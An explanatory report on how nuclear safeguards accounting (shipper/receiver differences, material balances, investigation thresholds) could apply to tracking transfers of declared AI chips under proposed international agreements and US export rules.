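# Reconciling Shipper and Receiver Records for Transfers of Declared AI Chips

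## Why both ends of a transfer keep records

Reconciling shipper and receiver records means comparing what the shipper says it sent in a transfer with what the receiver says and can show it received. Nuclear inspectors have made this comparison for decades. The same check could apply to AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. Under an international agreement to limit AI development, states would declare their chips to a verifying body (an international or jointly run organisation with inspection powers) and report each transfer of a declared chip from one holder to another.

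No treaty system of this kind operates for AI chips, though some have been proposed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a registry. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would place declared groups of chips under continuous on-site verification. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) rated rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable at the time of writing, and verifiable only after about five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanisms that vary in maturity and still need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Anyone designing such a system therefore has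 to draw on nuclear safeguards, export control and known smuggling cases.

### Why an agreement would count chips

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing hardware. Harack and colleagues consider hardware the easiest of these to place under verifiable controls, because it is a physical asset. Unlike a file, which anyone can copy, a chip can be in only one place at a time. Chip production is also concentrated. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a handful of companies design the hardware for frontier AI, and fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

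Scher and Thiergart argue that if a verifier can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that they are being used for permitted purposes, little hardware remains for a covert project. This argument depends on accounting for nearly all the chips, so a registry that lost a few each time they changed hands would undermine it, even if every remaining entry were correct. They would rather follow chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one large training run over many small sites.

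A chip registry faces several difficulties, some of which Scher and Thiergart concede. Millions of AI chips already exist, and they knew of no central tracking of them, so the first entries would depend on self-reporting and inspection. The kind of hardware that matters for AI could also change. A chip that drops out of the count is hard to find again because it is difficult to distinguish from other computer equipment at a distance. Border detectors can pick up radioactive material but not chips, a limit on the nuclear analogy that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) acknowledges. Large losses have already happened under US export controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

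### The gap between two inventories

When a chip is running in a data centre, a verifying body can send inspectors to read its serial number, watch the rack on camera, or send the chip a remote challenge. The chip answers the challenge with an attestation, a statement signed with a secret key inside the chip. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine a version of the remote challenge in which trusted servers time the chip's reply to estimate how far away it is. A chip in a crate can't reply because it has no power or network connection, and they conclude that the method would miss any diversion between export and installation.

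While chips are in transit, neither party counts them in its stock, because the shipper has already removed them and the receiver has not yet entered them. Hauliers, airlines and warehouse staff handle the crates, and few of them have any reason to look inside. If chips disappear during this period, neither party will find a shortfall in its own stock. Records from both ends, together with any papers the carrier produces, cover the interval.

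The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, collects far more information from shippers than from receivers. It gets quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show cumulative shipments. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs that would show what a site holds now, though one class of approved data centres is an exception.

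### A site as an account

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, starting from the accounts that each state keeps. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares these accounts to a bank's. A bank uses vaults and guards to stop robbers, but it also needs to know whether its own staff, or someone who got past the guards, have taken money. Accounts can reveal a loss by any route because they compare the money that should be there with the money that is. They do this after the event, so they can prevent theft only by deterring the thief. The handbook adds that physical protection matters most for material in a vault that nobody opens, and that accounts matter more as more people gain access. This applies to goods in transit, which many people handle.

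The nuclear equivalent of a bank account covers a "material balance area", which is a site, or part of one, where the operator can determine what enters, what leaves and what is present. In simplified form, the account has four entries:

- book inventory = opening stock + receipts − shipments
- material unaccounted for = book inventory − closing stock

The operator establishes the closing stock by physically counting or measuring it. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) writes the same relation as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB and PE are the physical inventories at the beginning and end of the period, X is the sum of all increases and Y is the sum of all decreases. A positive result means that the operator found less than the books show. For nuclear material, X and Y include changes inside the site, such as the plutonium that a reactor produces. A stock of chips does not change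 on its own, so outside the factories that make chips and the plants that scrap them, receipts and shipments would account for nearly all the change.

A transfer between two sites appears in both operators' accounts, as a debit for the shipper and a credit for the receiver. Each operator balances its own account, which makes fraud possible. The IAEA glossary lists overstated shipments and understated receipts among the ways to conceal a diversion. Either false entry lowers the operator's book inventory by the amount taken, so the account still balances when an inspector checks it. The inspector can detect the false entry only by comparing it with the other party's record. In nuclear accounting, the shipper/receiver difference is the quantity the shipper states minus the quantity the receiver measures.

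How much a gap matters depends on what someone could do with the missing material. The IAEA judges this using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. Allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacture, this is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Chips have no agreed equivalent, and one would probably be less stable. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that better algorithms may drastically raise what a developer can do with a given amount of hardware. If so, a number of missing chips that seems harmless one year could be worrying a few years later.

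### Items and bulk material

Nuclear accountants distinguish between items and bulk material. Items are units that an inspector can identify individually, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums, while bulk material is loose powder, liquid or gas. Accounting for items requires little more than counting them, reading their identifiers and checking that they are intact. For bulk material, accountants need scales, samples and laboratory analysis, and every measurement has some error.

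The error can be large compared with the losses that matter. For a plant that reprocesses plutonium, the IAEA glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation) on closing the material balance. If 800 kg of plutonium passed through such a plant between two inventories, the uncertainty would be about 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. The operator could not tell from the balance alone whether a gap of a few kilograms came from measurement error or theft.

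At a site that holds only items, material unaccounted for should be zero. *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats any other figure as a serious problem, since either an item has been lost, diverted or misplaced, or the bookkeeping is inadequate.

Chips are items, so a competent stock-keeper would not attribute a 1% gap in a shipment of 800, or eight chips, to the limits of counting. The IAEA classes even countable objects such as fuel pellets as bulk material where the operator does not identify each one, so a chip needs an identifier that survives the journey to be treated as an item. The parties also have to decide whether the item is the chip or the server that houses it, since a technician can open a server and take chips out.

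If an inspector can count chips exactly, the accounts used for nuclear material seem to carry over with little change, as does the practice of taking a report from each end of a transfer. The statistics that separate a real loss from measurement error appear much less necessary. Records can still be wrong, however, even when items can be counted exactly. The IAEA handbook notes that clerical errors remain at item facilities, although the problems of measurement fall away. A correct count also doesn't prove that the objects are genuine. The glossary's examples of concealment include dummy fuel assemblies left in place of real ones.

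### One shipment of 800 chips

A hypothetical shipment shows which records a transfer would produce. A server maker in one state sells 100 servers, each with eight AI chips, to a data-centre operator in another state. The shipper starts the month with 3,000 declared chips and the receiver with 1,000, and neither sends or receives any other chips that month.

On day 1 the verifying body receives advance notice of the transfer, as the IAEA does for international transfers of nuclear material. The IAEA handbook also advises the two states to agree on the point at which responsibility passes, and describes it as preferable for both sides to report the material under the same batch identity. Here responsibility passes when the receiver signs for the crates at its warehouse, and both parties use one transfer number.

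On day 10 the shipper's staff pack the servers, one to a crate, and write a packing list that gives each server's serial number with the identifiers of its eight chips. The shipper issues an invoice, takes 800 chips off its stock ledger and files its transfer report. The airline issues an air waybill, the document that travels with air freight, and its tracking system logs the crates at each stop. On day 15 the crates reach the receiver's warehouse, where staff count them and write a receiving report. On day 17 technicians open the crates, check the contents against the packing list and enter 800 chips in the inventory log. The receiver files its own transfer report on day 18. The chips cannot answer a remote challenge until the servers go into racks on day 30.

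| Day | Record | Who writes it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advance notice | Shipper's state | 800 chips, planned |
| 10 | Packing list | Shipper | 100 servers, 800 chips |
| 10 | Commercial invoice | Shipper | 100 servers |
| 10 | Stock ledger entry | Shipper | 800 chips out |
| 10 | Shipper's transfer report | Shipper | 800 chips by identifier |
| 10 | Air waybill | Airline | 100 crates |
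| 10–15 | Tracking data | Airline | 100 crates |
| 15 | Receiving report | Receiver's warehouse | 100 crates |
| 17 | Inventory log entry | Receiver | 800 chips in |
| 18 | Receiver's transfer report | Receiver | 800 chips by identifier |

Apart from the advance notice and the two transfer reports, these are mostly documents that ordinary trade already produces. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check waybills, tracking data, receiving reports and inventory logs against export licences, but they rate the effectiveness of documentation checks as low because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. Another weakness is that the invoice counts servers and the airline counts crates. If someone removed two chips from one server on the way, the invoice, waybill, tracking data and receiving report would all still agree on 100. Technicians would discover the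 loss on day 17 at the earliest, and only if they looked inside the servers.

The stock figures over the same weeks are as follows.

| | Shipper's books | Receiver's books | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dispatch | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Day 10 to day 17 | 2,200 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| After the receiver's entry | 2,200 | 1,800 | 4,000 |

For a week, 800 chips are in neither the shipper's stock nor the receiver's. The verifying body has to list them separately as "in transit" until the receiver's report allows it to close the entry.

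Suppose the shipper packs 99 servers, reports 100 and hides the last one. Its ledger shows 2,200 chips, and it can show an inspector exactly 2,200 while keeping the other eight in a different building. Its own account balances, but the receiver's report of 792 chips exposes the discrepancy. Likewise, a receiver that unpacks 800 chips and reports 792 has a balanced account, but the shipper's report contradicts it. In both cases the verifying body sees the same two numbers, 800 and 792, and would need the carrier's papers or an inspection to work out which party is wrong, or whether someone stole chips in transit.

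In ordinary trade, the buyer's self-interest helps catch shortfalls, since a buyer who has paid for 100 servers will usually complain if only 99 arrive. But a buyer who has arranged for the chips to go elsewhere has no reason to complain, and may report receiving the full shipment even if some or all of the chips are missing.

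## The shipper/receiver difference in nuclear accounting

If the shipper records 800 chips and the receiver counts 792, either eight chips are missing or someone recorded a wrong number. Differences in nuclear accounting are rarely this clear, because two honest laboratories that weigh and analyse the same drum of uranium powder will usually get slightly different results. The receiver therefore needs a way to decide which differences to investigate.

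The IAEA works out the shipper/receiver difference batch by batch, a batch being a portion of material that one set of measurements describes. With S for the shipper's stated quantity and R for the receiver's measurement, the difference is

- D = S − R

A positive D is an apparent loss and a negative D is an apparent gain. In the glossary's example, the shipper's figure for a drum of uranium dioxide is 100 kg, the receiver measures 95 kg, and D is 5 kg. The definition requires the receiver to measure, but the shipper only has to state a figure, which may come from an old label.

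### Booking the difference

Under the reporting rules in the IAEA's accounting handbook, the receiver first reports the receipt at the shipper's figure, so the two reports of the transfer show the same quantity and are easier to pair. If the receiver later measures a different amount, it reports D as a separate inventory change, dated to the day it determined the difference rather than the day the material arrived.

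In a hypothetical shipment of highly enriched uranium, the shipper states 10,000 g of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, and the receiver measures 9,970 g. The receiver already held 40,000 g.

| Entry in the receiver's books | Change | Book inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | | 40,000 g |
| Receipt, at the shipper's figure | +10,000 g | 50,000 g |
| Shipper/receiver difference | −30 g | 49,970 g |

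With this entry, the formula for the book inventory becomes:

- book inventory = opening stock + receipts at shippers' figures − shipments − D

If the next physical inventory finds 49,970 g, material unaccounted for is zero. If the receiver had not measured the shipment, its books would still show 50,000 g and the same inventory would leave 30 g unaccounted for. Investigators would then look inside the receiver's plant for a discrepancy that arose before the material arrived.

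Booking D separates the two problems, but it also gives a receiver that understates its receipts an accepted way to balance its account. An accounting system therefore can't let receivers write off differences of any size without question.

The IAEA's glossary also distinguishes adjustments from corrections. An adjustment records a shipper/receiver difference or material unaccounted for, and leaves the original figures unchanged. A correction fixes an identified mistake or replaces a figure with a better measurement, and must refer to the entry it changes. If the receiver measured 9,970 g but its clerk typed 9,790, a correction fixes the typo. The remaining 30 g difference from the shipper's figure stays on the record as an adjustment.

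### Testing whether the gap is more than error

Suppose the shipper sends a true quantity T and an amount L goes missing on the way. Each party's figure also contains an error, e_S for the shipper and e_R for the receiver:

- S = T + e_S
- R = T − L + e_R
- D = L + e_S − e_R

If nothing went missing, L is zero and D consists only of the two errors. The test assumes this and calculates how often errors alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed.

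The usual size of an error is its standard error, written σ. When the two errors are independent, their squares add:

- σ_D² = σ_S² + σ_R²
- σ_D = √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

The squares of σ_S and σ_R add even though D is a subtraction, because an error by either party can widen the gap. The standard deviation of D is smaller than σ_S + σ_R because independent errors sometimes partly cancel.

In the invented shipment, suppose the shipper's standard error is 8 g and the receiver's is 6 g. Then σ_D = √(64 + 36) = 10 g, and the observed difference of 30 g is three standard errors. If the errors follow the normal distribution, a gap that large, in either direction, would occur in about 0.3% of honest shipments, and a gap of more than two standard errors would occur in about 5%.

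The usual cut-off is two standard errors. Coleman (2023) calls this the "limit of error" in *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, a guide from the nuclear fuel company Westinghouse, and explains that because the calculation treats measurement uncertainty as the only cause of the difference, any other cause is more likely to push D over the limit. Other causes include clerical mistakes, unmeasured losses, uncorrected instruments and theft, and the test can't show which of them occurred.

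The receiver also needs σ_S, which the shipper may not provide. Coleman suggests that a receiver with similar equipment can assume the shipper's variance (the square of its standard error) equals its own, and so double its own variance to get the variance of the difference. In the example, this gives σ_D = √(36 + 36), or about 8.5 g, and a limit of 17 g instead of the correct 20 g. The receiver would then investigate some differences that the shipper's less precise instruments fully explain. Coleman also warns of the opposite mistake, in which a plant overestimates its errors and may eventually find material it never knew it had lost.

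### Random error, systematic error and shared calibration

A figure for the uranium-235 in a container usually comes from several operations, each with its own error. A statistical manual by the IAEA (1982) lists these operations as measuring the weight or volume, taking a sample, and analysing the sample for its element or isotope content.

Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. Systematic error, or bias, persists. A scale that reads 1 g heavy will do so every time, however often the operator repeats the weighing. In Coleman's model, the receiver divides each random variance by the number of measurements and leaves the systematic variances whole:

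- σ_R² = random variance ÷ number of measurements + systematic variance

The receiver's 6 g in the example might combine 3.6 g of random error with 4.8 g of systematic error, since 3.6² + 4.8² = 36. Four times as many measurements would halve the random part to 1.8 g, but σ_R would fall only to about 5.1 g.

The distinction matters even more when a shipment contains many containers. Random errors of 1 g on each of 100 containers partly cancel and typically leave an error of about 10 g in the total, whereas a 1 g bias on each adds up to 100 g.

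Systematic error can also break the assumption that the parties' errors are independent. Suppose both calibrate their scales against the same reference weight, and that uncertainty about this weight contributes 4 g to each standard error. The shared error has the same sign in S and R, so it drops out when the receiver subtracts one from the other. The general formula takes this into account through the covariance, which measures how far the two errors move together:

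- σ_D² = σ_S² + σ_R² − 2 × covariance

Here the covariance is 4² = 16, so σ_D² = 64 + 36 − 32 = 68 and σ_D is about 8.2 g. A receiver that ignored the covariance would calculate σ_D as 10 g and set its limit at 20 g instead of the correct 16.5 g or so. It would then accept an 18 g gap as ordinary error.

An error that the shipper and receiver share does not appear in D. If the reference weight makes both scales read 5 g high, S and R will agree, and both sets of books will list 5 g of uranium that doesn't exist. The shared error does not by itself conceal a loss in transit, because the missing material still appears in D.

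### When US rules require an investigation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires both the shipper and the receiver to report any domestic transfer of one gram or more of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235. The rules are in Part 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*. The shipper must file by the close of the next working day and the receiver within ten days of receipt, according to the 10 June 2026 text in the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online edition. A site that receives material from abroad must complete both the shipper's and the receiver's halves of the form and run its own tests of weight and enrichment.

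The duty to investigate a difference depends on how useful the material would be for making a bomb. NRC's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) sets out three categories. Category I begins at 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Category II covers smaller amounts of the same materials, down to 500 g of plutonium or 1 kg of uranium-235, and 10 kg or more of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. Category III covers still smaller amounts, and 10 kg or more of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10%, which includes ordinary reactor fuel.

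Part 74 calls these categories "formula quantities", "moderate strategic significance" and "low strategic significance". The thresholds below come from the eCFR.

| Type of site or material | Minimum difference | Unit of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Low strategic significance | 500 g of uranium-235 | Shipment; also batch where IAEA-related rules require it |
| Enrichment plants producing such material | 500 g of uranium-235 | Batch and shipment |
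| Moderate strategic significance | 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233, or 300 g of uranium-235 | Batch and shipment |
| Formula quantities | 0.5% of the amount or 50 g, whichever is larger | Container or lot, and shipment; also batch where IAEA-related rules require it |

In every row the difference must also be statistically significant. The rule defines this as more than twice the standard error of the difference, except for enrichment plants, where it doesn't define "significant". The wording for material of moderate strategic significance was the same on 13 August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Special Nuclear Material of Moderate Strategic Significance*. Part 74 may change, however. A list of planned NRC rule revisions from HPS (2026), a professional society for radiation protection, includes it among the parts that a proposal on microreactors would affect.

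The Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear weapons complex, has used the same kind of two-part test. In the mid-1990s, its Order 5633.3B required an investigation when a difference was statistically significant and also exceeded 50 g of fissile material or 5 g of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads.

These quantities apply to unexplained differences. A site that discovers an actual loss or theft must notify the NRC within an hour, without waiting to determine whether the amount exceeds 50 g or 500 g.

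### Why the rules combine significance with quantity

Taking gains and losses alike, most of the US rules come down to one condition, where Q is the minimum quantity for the material:

- investigate if |D| is greater than both 2σ_D and Q

For a 10,000 g shipment at a site with formula quantities, 0.5% and 50 g are the same amount. The hypothetical 30 g difference is three standard errors from zero, but the rule does not require an investigation. The table compares this difference with other results for a shipment of the same size.

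| D | σ_D | D ÷ σ_D | Above 50 g? | Investigation required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | 10 g | 3.0 | No | No |
| 60 g | 10 g | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 150 g | 100 g | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 250 g | 100 g | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |

As instruments improve, σ_D shrinks, and a statistical test on its own would flag smaller and smaller gaps. Coleman observes that slight biases between facilities are normal, so two very precise laboratories could repeatedly fail the test over a few grams that nobody took. The minimum quantity stops them from spending time on such small differences.

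A fixed threshold alone causes too many false alarms for large shipments. Suppose a delivery of reactor-fuel material contains 200 kg of uranium-235 and σ_D is 0.2% of that, or 400 g. Measurement error alone would push the gap past a 500 g threshold in about one honest delivery in five. Adding the statistical condition raises the threshold to 800 g and reduces false alarms to about 5% of honest deliveries.

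One weakness of the combination is that a difference under Q does not require an investigation, however certain the loss. A thief who took just under 50 g from each shipment would need a little over 500 shipments to collect the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235. The rule for formula quantities separately limits the net difference that builds up over six months, but its stated purpose is to find and reduce measurement bias.

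Less precise measurement also lets a receiver leave larger differences uninvestigated. A receiver whose σ_D is 100 g need not investigate a gap of 150 g, but would have to if its σ_D were 10 g. Part 74 limits this to some extent by requiring sites to control their measurement errors. Coleman recommends another approach for facilities outside the United States. The parties agree on how large a loss in a single consignment would matter to them, and the receiver assumes that a loss of this size has occurred until the measurements show otherwise. In practice, D has to be below the agreed quantity by a margin, such as two standard errors.

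With an agreed quantity of 50 g and a σ_D of 10 g, the limit would be 50 − 20 = 30 g, exactly the difference in the invented shipment. With a σ_D of 100 g, the limit would be −150 g, so even a shipment with no apparent difference would fail. This puts the burden of bad measurement on the people who measure badly, but they may have to hold many honest shipments.

Some plants already do more than the US rules require. Staff at Coleman's reference plant investigate any batch difference above the limit of error, even though differences rarely reach 500 g, and put the most effort into the largest risks. For significant anomalies between 10 g and 500 g, Coleman advises using discretion and weighing the cost of an inquiry against the combined effect of many small problems.

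### What individual containers can reveal

A single figure for D loses information when a shipment contains several containers. In *Detection and Analysis of Shipper-Receiver Differences*, Coggshall (1969) considered the common case in which both parties measure each container. He sought the best technique for deciding whether the differences were within random error or showed a pattern of diversion or a shift in the measuring process. He used the lot total, each container's difference, each party's separate measurements and the order in which the receiver measured the containers.

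The invented shipment shows why the extra data help. Let the 10,000 g travel in ten equal containers whose errors are independent, so that each container's difference has a standard error of about 3.2 g. The total of 30 g could arise in several ways:

- Each container is about 3 g short. None of them looks unusual alone, but purely random errors would all fall in the same direction only about once in 500 shipments. A difference in calibration is a likely explanation.
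- Nine containers agree and one is 30 g short. That is more than nine standard errors, and suggests either that someone opened the container or that someone misrecorded its weight.
- The first five containers that the receiver measured agree, and the next five are each 6 g short. The receiver should check whether its instrument shifted halfway through.

These patterns narrow down the possible causes but don't prove which one is right. A patient thief could take 3 g from every container so that the loss would look like a calibration error. But a receiver that kept only the total would have no reason to treat the three cases differently.

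Coggshall also notes that receivers generally made their measurements without knowing the shipper's values. This protects the test, because a technician who has already seen "1,000 g" on the paperwork may repeat a reading of 970 g until it comes closer, but accept a first reading of 999 g. The receiver's errors then depend on the shipper's figure, and D shrinks whether or not material is missing. Unlike the dependence created by a shared reference weight, this kind can hide a real loss.

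### Receivers that accept the shipper's figure

If a receiver copies the shipper's figure into its books instead of measuring the shipment, D will be zero regardless of what arrived.

Receivers have practical reasons to accept at least part of a shipper's data. Fuel plants receive uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, in large steel cylinders. Weighing a cylinder is fairly simple, but sampling and analysing every one is expensive. According to Coleman, a shipper/receiver check can therefore be as basic as comparing gross weights, with the receiver accepting the shipper's figures for uranium content and enrichment without checking them.

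Coleman judges that a weight check would probably catch a true loss in transit, since removing material makes a cylinder lighter. It would not catch a bias in the shipper's laboratory. If the shipper slightly overstates the enrichment, the cylinder weighs what it should, both parties' records agree and the error enters the receiver's material balance. The amount may be too small to notice in one accounting period, but it accumulates over years of deliveries from the same supplier. If a plant takes in 2,000 kg of uranium-235 a year and the shipper's figures are 0.05% too high, the plant's books show 1 kg a year that it never received. When the plant later measures its finished fuel correctly, the missing kilogram looks like a loss inside the plant.

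As a remedy, Coleman recommends choosing at least 15 batches at random in each accounting period, taking at least two samples from each and analysing every sample twice. The repeated analyses show how consistent the laboratory is, while differences between samples from one batch show how well the shipper mixed and sampled its material. The receiver can also keep a running total of shipper/receiver differences for each shipper, with limits that widen as the errors accumulate, to see whether a small difference keeps recurring in the same direction.

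An inspector who reads the accounts needs to know which figures the receiver measured. The IAEA's reporting format has a field for this, in which M means that the site measured the batch, N that another site did, and L that the site is repeating a value from another site's earlier measurement without measuring again. If a receiver weighs the uranium but accepts the shipper's enrichment figure, the whole entry still counts as "measured". An inspector who relied on the code alone could therefore mistake data that came partly from the shipper for an independent check.

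### What changes when the goods are items

Chips can be counted exactly, so σ_S and σ_R can both be zero, which makes σ_D and the limit of error zero as well. Any nonzero difference then needs an explanation. US nuclear rules already come close to this standard for the most sensitive material. Part 74 treats a single item that is out of place, or whose integrity has been violated, as an alarm, no matter how few grams it contains.

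A chip count is free of measurement error only if someone counts the chips. A warehouse that counts 100 crates and multiplies by the eight chips per crate on the packing list has accepted the shipper's value, much like a fuel plant that weighs a cylinder but copies the enrichment from the shipper's records. Part 74 lets certain sites skip a new measurement when a sealed source (radioactive material inside a capsule) returns to the licensee that made and shipped it, but only if the capsule is intact, its unique identity is certain, and the quantity booked equals the quantity originally shipped. A buyer that opens no servers and relies on another company's list has much weaker grounds for skipping its own count.

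The IAEA's manual defines a measurement error as the difference between the measured value and the true one, and a mistake as any difference between the reported value and the measured one. Its statistical methods assume that the data contain no mistakes. Records of items have no measurement error, but they can still contain mistakes. For example, a clerk can scan one label twice, mistype a digit or enter a server under the wrong transfer.

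The formula for σ_D describes only instrument error, so an operator would have to estimate the rate of clerical mistakes from its own past records. Even a low rate matters when there are many identifiers. If each reading has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, a shipment of 800 chips read at both ends has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. The discrepancy would typically involve a single identifier, and staff could often resolve it by rereading the chip. Nuclear accountants would record the result as a correction, or as an adjustment if the chip is missing.

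The difference between the shipped and received counts cannot reveal a substitution. Suppose 800 chips leave, someone replaces one with a broken chip from another source, and 800 chips arrive. Then D = 800 − 800 = 0. To find the substitution, the receiver has to compare identifiers one by one, which would show that one listed chip is missing and one unlisted chip has arrived. If the replacement carries a copy of the original chip's label, the identifiers will match too.

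## Which chip transfers must be reported, now and under treaty proposals

Before a shipper and a receiver can compare identifiers, they have to agree that a reportable transfer took place. If a company doesn't count moving servers between two of its own buildings as a transfer but the verifying body does, 800 chips can leave one address with no record of where they went. US export rules and treaty proposals define reportable transfers differently, and both require much more of the shipper than of the receiver.

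### Defining a declared transfer

One workable definition of a declared transfer is any event that changes a declared chip's location or holder, or whether the chip still exists. Whoever held the chip before the event reports what left, and whoever holds it afterwards reports what arrived, both by chip identifier. The holder is whoever has physical control, which may not be the owner, since a data centre can run chips that belong to a leasing company.

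| Event | Does the chip move? | Who reports it leaving | Who reports it arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale with delivery | Yes | Seller | Buyer |
| Move between two sites of one company | Yes | Sending site | Receiving site |
| Board sent for repair | Yes | Data centre | Repair shop |
| Board returned after repair | Yes | Repair shop | Data centre |
| Data centre sold with its chips in place | No | Old operator | New operator |
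| Scrapping | Usually | Last holder | No receiver, so a witness certifies the destruction |

Moves within one company are the hardest to check, because the same management writes both reports. The receiving site's report may reveal that a driver stole a crate, but it is little use if the company itself is diverting chips. For these moves, the verifying body would need evidence from outside the company, such as an inspector's count.

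The definition also needs deadlines. If the receiver of the hypothetical 800 chips had the ten days that US nuclear rules allow, its report would be due on day 25, five days before the servers go into racks, so it would have to open the servers to report on time. If it could wait until installation, it could check each chip remotely, but a data centre behind on construction might then leave crates in a warehouse for months without reporting anything.

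### Servers, repairs and sales in place

AI chips often travel inside servers, so a rule that covered only loose chips would miss much of the trade. Export rules commonly exempt a foreign-made product if only a small share of its value is US content. A new US control on data centres has no such exemption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A covered US chip therefore remains controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

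For a registry to stay accurate, holders would also have to record which chips are in which server, even when nothing leaves the building. A technician who swaps chips between two servers in the same hall has not made a transfer, because neither the site nor the holder has changed. But if one of those servers is later sold and the seller copies the old list of its contents, the seller's report will list chips that are still in the hall.

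A repair can change which chips a data centre holds without changing how many. Suppose a data centre sends out a board with eight chips, one of them faulty, and the repair shop replaces the faulty chip. Eight chips come back, but one is new, and the shop still has the faulty one. If nobody had to report the repair, the verifying body would find an unknown chip in the data centre and have no record of where the missing one went. Reports of both transfers, to the shop and back, would show that the shop received the old chip and supplied the new one.

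A change of owner is easier to verify than most transfers if the chips don't move. When one operator buys another's data centre, the chips stay in their racks, powered and connected to the network, and both parties can count them on the same day. If only the financial owner changes and the same operator keeps running the chips, the change is not a transfer under the definition above. The verifying body might still want to know about it, because the new owner could later order the chips moved.

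Renting out computing power is a separate case, because a customer abroad can use a chip that never moves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules. The new interim final rule narrows that position. A registry of transfers could leave out rentals if someone else checks what the chips are doing, but it could not then show who benefits from them.

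### Transfer rules in the draft superintelligence agreement

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* regulates transfers mainly in two articles, one on gathering existing chips into monitored sites and one on the production and sale of new chips. States would report to its verifying body, the Coalition Technical Body.

Its basic unit is the "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they share a location, have fast enough links between their servers, or work together over a network. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so three in the same building would form a covered cluster. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, so chips as fast as the H100 but with twice its memory would exceed it at nine chips instead of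 17.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would move all its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". It would then update the register at least every 90 days. The first 120 days would be a weak point, because chips could be moved before any register listed them. The draft lets inspectors accompany domestic authorities during the moves and lets the technical body demand chain-of-custody records, which show who had the chips at each stage. The power to demand these records appears in the paragraph on this initial consolidation, so it is unclear whether it would extend to transfers years later.

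For any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, the state must give at least 14 days' notice, and the technical body must approve the transfer before it goes ahead. The hypothetical shipment, with notice on day 1 and dispatch on day 10, would break this rule, since it could leave on day 15 at the earliest. Inspectors would be able to watch the transfer.

For international transfers, the sending and receiving states must also coordinate with the technical body on "routing, custody, and receipt". This is the closest the transfer provisions come to requiring a receiver's report, but they set no form or deadline for one. Coordinating on receipt could mean sending a signed list of 800 identifiers or just a message that the aircraft has landed. The provisions also don't require anyone to open the crates. States may make emergency transfers without the usual notice for safety or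 security reasons, but the technical body must verify afterwards that the transfer happened as reported. The treaty paragraph does not require this verification for ordinary transfers.

The 90-day registers partly make up for this. After an international sale of 800 chips, the sending state's next register should list 800 fewer and the receiving state's 800 more, with the same serial numbers. But the two states may update on different dates. If the sender's register is due on day 20 and the receiver's on day 90, the chips could be missing from both for 70 days. If the dates are reversed, both registers could list them for 70 days. The technical body could use the advance notice to explain either discrepancy, but it might wait months to learn that part of a shipment had not arrived.

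For a domestic transfer, one state compiles the register entries for both ends. If the state collects separate figures from the two sites, it might still catch a company that loses chips. But if the state itself is hiding chips, its register gives the technical body no independent second record.

### Broken chips and small lots

Under the draft, broken, surplus and decommissioned chips would count as working chips until the technical body coordinated certification of their destruction, so a state could not remove a chip from its register just by calling it scrap. The technical body would have better evidence about scrapped chips than about chips a company sells domestically, because scrapping involves approved methods, oversight and a destruction certificate, while the draft names no particular document to confirm that a chip sold domestically has arrived. The draft also bans the salvage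 or resale of components without express authorisation, which would make it harder to rebuild a working server from supposedly broken parts.

The draft has no separate rule for repairs, so a board sent to a repair shop would presumably need 14 days' notice each way, although the owner might be able to file both notices together. A repair shop that held three eight-chip H100 boards at once would itself have to be a declared facility, because its 24 chips would exceed the 16-chip limit whether or not they worked.

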